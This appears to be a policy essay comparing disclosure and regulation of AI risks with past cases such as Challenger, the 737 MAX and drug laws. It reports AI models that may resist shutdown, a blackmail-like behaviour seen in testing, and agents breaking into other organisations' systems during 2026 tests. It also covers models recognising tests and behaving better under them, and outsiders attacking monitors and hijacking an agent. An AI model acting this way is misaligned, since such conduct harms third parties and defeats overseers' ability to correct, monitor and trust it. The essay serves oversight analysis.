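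The most striking disclosure is Anthropic's share prospectus, which the company submitted confidentially in draft on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. Reporters saw a version in September. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", its models might resist being shut down, and the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Risks fill 28 per cent of the prospectus's 335 pages. They filled about 14 per cent of the earlier prospectus from SpaceX, which owns xAI, based on the page counts in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

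Risk disclosures in a prospectus are limited evidence of candour, because American law lets investors sue over a serious risk that was left out, so even a secretive company would list its risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic presents behaviour resembling blackmail as something advanced future systems might do, although the company had already seen it in a test.

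Other parts of the prospectus are more informative because they could put off customers. In the September draft, Anthropic conceded that its models may know when it is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. DuPont's lawyers would probably not have let it tell investors that its toxicology tests might not work. The prospectus is therefore evidence against the prediction that developers will hide their findings, but it also suggests that companies disclose more when the law penalizes omissions than they do out of goodwill.

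### Advertising distant dangers

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, explains this frankness differently. He thinks AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He also notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised the industry's voluntary rules.

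Researchers with nothing to sell were worried about extinction long before these companies had products, and some of the field's most respected academics signed the May 2023 open letter about it. This is the best reply to the claim that the companies warn of extinction to distract from present harms and avoid regulation. The companies have also disclosed present harms. Anthropic's prospectus also covers users at risk of suicide and children who get round its age limit, and the company reported the blackmail test on the day the tested model went on sale. The strategy would also be risky, because telling a government that your product might kill everyone could invite regulation.

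I think this reply refutes the claim that warnings about the distant future are mainly a trick, but part of Kayser-Bril's argument still holds. Companies speak most freely about dangers for which nobody can yet sue them. Once someone sues, they sound more like older industries. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a March 2026 trial that the evidence of addiction was too weak to blame their products. A developer's openness about extinction risk is therefore poor evidence that it will be open about a harm that could cost it money next year.

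### Exit agreements and economic research

OpenAI has silenced staff much as tobacco companies did. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has criticised loose use of the term "outside view", refused to sign, and said the shares at stake were about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped it and released most former employees from the promise.

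OpenAI admitted that the agreements existed, so this case doesn't depend on disputed testimony. Because they applied to criticism of any kind, they may have been an ordinary attempt to protect the company's reputation. But they would still have kept safety concerns quiet, and the public found out about the agreements only because someone gave up the money.

The evidence on OpenAI's economic research is weaker. In December 2025 Wired reported, mostly from anonymous sources, that the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of the research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said that it had widened the team's work and that the research was rigorous. If the sources are right, OpenAI both hid findings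 and declined to study a risk. The research concerned jobs, and bad news about jobs could turn customers and politicians against the company.

### How quickly developers disclosed the 2026 incidents

AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems several times in 2026. The dates help distinguish concealment from failure to notice.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Made public | First to disclose |
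|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face attack shows why it matters when a company discovers a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly within a day, which was very quick compared with DuPont. It published a technical report in August, and let outside researchers investigate and publish their own reports. Its main failure was that it didn't find out what its agents had done until a week after they had finished.

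Anthropic's breaches are harder to interpret. The company announced them more than three months after the earliest one occurred, but if it had only just found them, the delay was due to poor monitoring, not concealment. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, which suggests that Anthropic may have searched its records because of what had happened at OpenAI. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. In these cases the developer held most of the evidence, so an outsider can't check when it first knew.

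All the incidents in the table involved another organisation, whose engineers might have noticed the intrusion and traced it. That raises q, the chance of exposure, and gives a developer a good reason to disclose the incident first. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a dangerous event that happened entirely inside its own systems.

### Protection for employees who speak

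Such an event would probably become public only if an employee reported it, and the law now gives employees some protection. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. An agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully block one today. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

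The California law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on more general laws. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them, but not leaks to the press. The people who told Axios about their companies' unreleased models therefore could not rely on it.

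In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. If managers at such a company hid a danger and its prospectus was misleading as a result, an employee could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, even if the danger did not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

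Stronger whistleblower protections make exposure more likely, which should discourage companies from hiding findings. But in the model of testing above, a higher chance of exposure also makes a company less willing to test for dangers, which leaves employees with less to report. Whistleblower laws are therefore much more useful where developers also have a duty to test.

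## Companies judging the safety of their own products

A company that sells a dangerous product may know about the danger and conceal it, or its own staff may have examined the product and wrongly concluded that it was safe. The release decision may be the same in both cases, but the two cases imply different things about AI developers that care about safety.

Suppose a product would earn a company 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. A calculating company knows this but expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, so its expected loss is 0.5 and it sells. A sincere company counts the harm to everyone but puts the probability at 1 per cent, so it also calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and sells. The calculating company would stop if it began to care about its victims as much as about itself, but the sincere company already does and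 needs a better estimate of the risk.

If companies in the precedents calculated that the risk was worth taking, a developer's concern for safety is therefore strong evidence that it will hold back, but it is much weaker evidence if those companies sincerely misjudged the risk. Such misjudgements also tend to favour the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in 2024 that without hard constraints a company in a race can easily slip into "motivated reasoning" and cut its tests short, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

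### How damage became normal at NASA

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage and concluded that the ring had enough material to spare and that a second ring would hold if it failed. When later flights came back with similar damage, the engineers expected it and treated it as an acceptable risk, even though the design had ruled it out. Each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement.

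In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the launch schedule. Engineers had openly reported the erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, and managers had reviewed it before each flight.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol recommended not launching *Challenger* unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers objected that the rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been made to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove a launch was safe. They couldn't prove it was unsafe, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.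 The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The engineers had data that would have made a much better case. That night's discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather, so the people in the meeting missed a link between cold and damage that would have justified a delay. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had caused damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven damaging ones is about 1 in 300.

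### Boeing as its own inspector

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer do much of the safety assessment. Barkett and colleagues trace the aircraft's problems to competition from Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing fitted larger engines to the existing 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also hoped to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

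The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down. Boeing originally meant it to act only in rare, steep climbs, but during development gave it more power over the tail and let it rely on a single sensor. Each time, the company's assessors judged the change acceptable. Boeing employees authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. Some of the agency's engineers questioned the certification process, but their managers overruled them, according to a congressional investigation.

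The same investigation described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency.

The FAA had reason to delegate, since manufacturers know their aircraft better than anyone else and it had relied on them through decades of improving safety. That record made it easy to stop checking. Sincere error doesn't explain everything that happened, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

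### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers now combine all four mechanisms behind these disasters. *Production pressure* means staff who want to delay a model have to persuade colleagues who want to ship it. *False assurance from past success* arises when a developer treats good test scores and the uneventful release of one model as evidence that the next is safe. *Structural secrecy* can arise even when nobody hides anything, because the safety and product teams work separately and testers may document a danger but have no power over the launch. *Weakened oversight* arises because most people who can assess the newest models work for the companies that build them.

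OpenAI's GPT-4o update fits this account well, since the company trusted favourable numbers over its testers' unease. A more careful document can also give false assurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that its models are unlikely to be severely misaligned (working against their developers' intentions) without anyone knowing. One relies on the company's experience with its earlier models. NASA also reasoned from experience, and was wrong because the next launch was colder than any before it. Anthropic says its own argument has a similar weakness, because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

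Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their case. Their evidence would also fit companies that are learning, and they can't prove that deviance is being normalized now, because a full record of it exists only after a disaster. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an odd result from an AI model is a warning or normal behaviour. AI companies also know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organisation stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

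Weakened oversight is the mechanism that fits AI developers least well. The FAA gave up some of the independence it once had, whereas AI developers began with almost no outside oversight and accepted more in 2026. Having no regulator may still be no better than having one that has become too close to the industry.

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether executives made their choices deliberately or drifted into them, and a court may obtain some. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are only allegations so far.

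### What happens when the maker pays

Medicine has the best statistics on assessments that a manufacturer sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those that were not. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies to find the same. There was too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship affected findings on side effects.

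On the usual checks of method, sponsored studies did about as well as other studies at assigning patients to treatments at random, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, and her co-authors list other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including the choice of research question and of which results to report, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Similarly, an outsider could confirm that an AI developer ran its tests correctly but miss that the developer had chosen the wrong tests.

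The Cochrane review compares studies that differed in more than their funding. Companies may, for instance, mostly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, avoids this problem. Polluting factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees, less than a complete set of measurements would have cost. This suggests that auditors never took some of the readings they reported.

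Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning.
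- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, improved the most.

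Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Still, Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. These rules did little good while factories chose and paid their auditors.

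AI evaluators work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and nobody rechecks a random sample of the evaluators' work. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for an evaluation. Faculty is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to such commercial ties.

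METR is better placed because, according to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. But it still needs developers to give it access, so it has a reason to be agreeable even if they don't pay it. The record so far is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, partly because a staff survey it relied on was too small and badly framed. Anthropic then gave METR much more information for its next review.

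### Setting the threshold and judging the result

A frontier developer usually decides what level of danger would require action, designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how much depends on interpretation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly accounts for the difference. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its development work. In August it judged that it had not reached the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

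METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

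These judgements can differ without anyone being dishonest. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is not enough for Anthropic to show that it is below 2, or for its critics to show that it is above 2. The decision therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it did on the night before *Challenger* flew. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" do so.

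Unlike O-rings, AI models can recognise a test. During tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it thought it was being tested. The Greek news site LiFO reports that the model showed signs of suspicion in about 13 per cent of automated scenarios, and that models tend to follow their rules more strictly when they detect a test. Good results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. Outside testers don't solve this by themselves, since a model can recognise their tests too.

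### The outside checks of 2026

Outsiders can still correct a developer's sincere mistakes if they see enough evidence and can publish what they find. The main checks of 2026 gave them very different amounts of access:

| Check | Access | Right to publish | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Six days on site | Published their findings | Finished in August |
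| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews, no unrestricted access | Main conclusions, but not most of the key evidence | Finished in November |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but narrow redactions | Under way |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Differs by assessor | Agreements signed on 16 November |

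Short visits have already been useful. METR and Redwood, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, their attack worked about half the time. In each case the company had missed something and let outsiders look for it, as we'd expect if it was sincerely mistaken rather than hiding problems.

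The Hugging Face investigation shows the limits of a short visit. OpenAI at first gave the three investigators only two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Barkett and colleagues would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

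Access matters most when the evaluator finds nothing wrong. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If an evaluator with full access would find such a fault 80 per cent of the time, a clean report reduces the chance to about 5 per cent. If limited access lowers that detection rate to 30 per cent, a clean report reduces the chance only to about 15 per cent.

Evaluators' right to publish was in dispute for much of the autumn. In September Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cited sources who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies disputed parts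 of this account. Under an older agreement, Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing.

Anthropic's later terms are better. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's embedded team may publicly challenge redactions, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Newer evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

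OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind, Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company has not approved. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

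These limits would obstruct the same information that structural secrecy keeps from decision makers. An engineer who has noticed something odd may not be on the approved list, and may be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. But OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

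None of these evaluators can stop a release. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a model advance to wider use only on positive evidence that it is safe, and that whoever can halt it be independent of whoever wants to ship it. At AI companies, the same executives still decide whether to ship a model and whether to halt it. Amodei now proposes laws that would require audits and embedded evaluators, but until such laws exist, evaluators can only warn the company and the public.

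A warning also has to arrive in time. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to avoid this problem by assessing whole companies, including their unreleased models, at intervals instead of at each launch. OpenAI's first assessments don't cover how the company decides whether to release a model. Transluce and OpenAI intend to include some information about that in a second assessment, planned for early 2027.

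## Whether rules arrive before or after harm

Outside evaluators can tell an AI company that its model is dangerous, but only a government can forbid its release. In most of the precedents, governments acted late. If they act earlier on AI, developers may hold dangerous models back even if they have the same incentives as the firms in those precedents.

Regulatory lag, the delay before a government controls a dangerous product, can mean any of three intervals:

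- from the first credible warning to the first binding rule
- from the first harm to the first rule, which is negative if the rule comes first
- from the first rule to effective enforcement, when somebody checks on firms and can stop or punish those that disobey

A short delay at one stage of regulation doesn't imply a short delay at the others. Britain made its first rules for asbestos factories in 1931, which was 33 years after the first clear warning, and had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

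### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why some lag is hard to avoid. A government can easily redirect a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested heavily, customers depend on the product, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads.

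In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei mentions this dilemma when he explains why Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take, so he feared that stricter laws would impose pointless duties and miss the real risks. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

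California's SB 1047 shows how a rule written before harm occurs can stop covering the technology it was meant for. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a forecast that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model just over the computing threshold would then have been exempt because it cost too little, and the state could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar one.

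The difficulty of predicting the future was only part of the problem. An early draft also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as the large ones, but legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade associations objected.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat boilers had been exploding in public for two decades before Congress acted, so the difficulty of foreseeing harm that Collingridge's dilemma describes doesn't explain the delay. Explosions began killing people on American steamboats in 1816. The next year Philadelphia's city council called for regular inspections, but the state legislature did nothing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838, less than three months after all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people.

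The 1838 law required owners to have their boats inspected, but didn't define a safe boiler. Federal judges, who knew little about steam engines, chose the inspectors, and boat owners paid the inspectors for each inspection. Many people who understood boilers couldn't serve as inspectors because they made their living from steamboats.

In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing another boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stronger law 33 days later, which required inspectors to test boilers under water pressure and required engineers and pilots to hold licences. Enforcement still varied from place to place. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed well over 1,000 people. Congress created a central inspection service in 1871.

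The first rule came in 1838, 22 years after the first deaths, and effective enforcement took at least another 14 years, or 33 if we count to the central service. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* concludes from this and other cases that regulation works only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way of adapting to new technology. That may be too strong a conclusion from a handful of cases, but the 1838 law had none of the three.

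### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Congress reacted much faster to a poisonous medicine. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol. No law required safety testing, and the company had tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety. The solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

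President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. Companies now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA could block the sale. But officials had been asking for a stronger drug law since 1933, five years before this one passed. Congress added the requirement to show safety before sale only after the poisonings.

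That requirement protected Americans from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the evidence incomplete, which restarted the clock. In November 1961 the doctor Widukind Lenz warned that the drug was causing severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for testing.

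Congress strengthened the law again in October 1962, eleven months after Lenz's warning. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. Proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since the drug worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and public alarm about thalidomide gave him the votes for reforms he already wanted.

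The lag therefore depends on what counts as the product. The first child injured by thalidomide was born in December 1956, nearly six years before the 1962 rules. But the rule that protected most Americans from the drug was already 22 years old when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it. If a government gains the power to hold back AI models after one disaster, it may later prevent a quite different one, provided people survive the first.

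| Case | First warning to rule | First harm to rule | Rule to effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1838 | 21 years | 22 years | 14 to 33 years |
| Safety of new drugs, 1938 | 5 years | About 8 months | Almost none |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | 11 months | Nearly 6 years | Almost none for new drugs; two decades for many older ones |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Rule came before identified harm to people | 16 months to legal force |

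### The Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and use of CFCs. Governments acted before CFCs had harmed people but after CFCs had done other harm, though people often cite the protocol as a case of governments acting before the harm.

Scientists had known since 1974 that CFCs could release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent. But when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody had firmly established that CFCs caused this ozone hole. Researchers were still flying through it to collect the decisive measurements, and strong evidence of ozone loss over populated areas came only in March 1988. No doctor could attribute a particular patient's skin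 cancer or cataract to ozone loss.

Governments therefore acted after damage to the atmosphere had begun but before anyone could identify a victim, on a plausible but unproven theory of the cause. This was thirteen years after the warning, although the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

Three things made early action easier. Chemical companies expected that they could make substitutes. Few companies produced CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Producers also had a commercial reason to want rules that bound their rivals as well as themselves. In 1986 the American industry's association endorsed international limits.

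The treaty was also easy to tighten, and its members reviewed the evidence regularly. It originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, but by 1992 members had agreed to end production in those countries by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer could gain little by moving to one.

The guidelines for recombinant DNA came even earlier, before any known harm, and a single funder could withdraw funding from most of the researchers who disobeyed them.

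AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies build frontier models, and some of them want common rules. An older model can partly replace a dangerous new one, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models far more than DuPont depended on CFCs. No international agreement exists to stop developers elsewhere from taking the business.

### What AI laws can do in December 2026

Most AI laws now in force require developers to publish their test results but do not let officials stop a release.

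| Law | Status | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, but it requires no approval beforehand |
| EU AI Act, duties for "high-risk" uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, if a system doesn't meet the requirements |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, disclosure and incident reports |
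| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No, they organise auditing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | No, disclosure and audits |
| US federal statute on frontier safety | None | Not applicable |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models, because it expected to regulate particular uses, such as screening job applicants. The EU added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk uses, including applicant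 screening, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

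California's later laws concern the auditors. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent evaluators, but doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

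The original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Illinois's law goes further than SB 53 by requiring outside audits, but Amodei still classes all three laws as transparency legislation.

States have also abandoned stricter rules. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President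 or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### Bills before Congress

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and the White House Accord is voluntary. House committees had approved eleven AI bills by September, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

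The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike the drug law of 1938, the bill would not require a developer to show that a model was safe before using it. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed, and ban the release of superintelligence.

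Much of the argument in Congress is over preemption, or federal law overriding state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan now wants stricter state laws to survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him.

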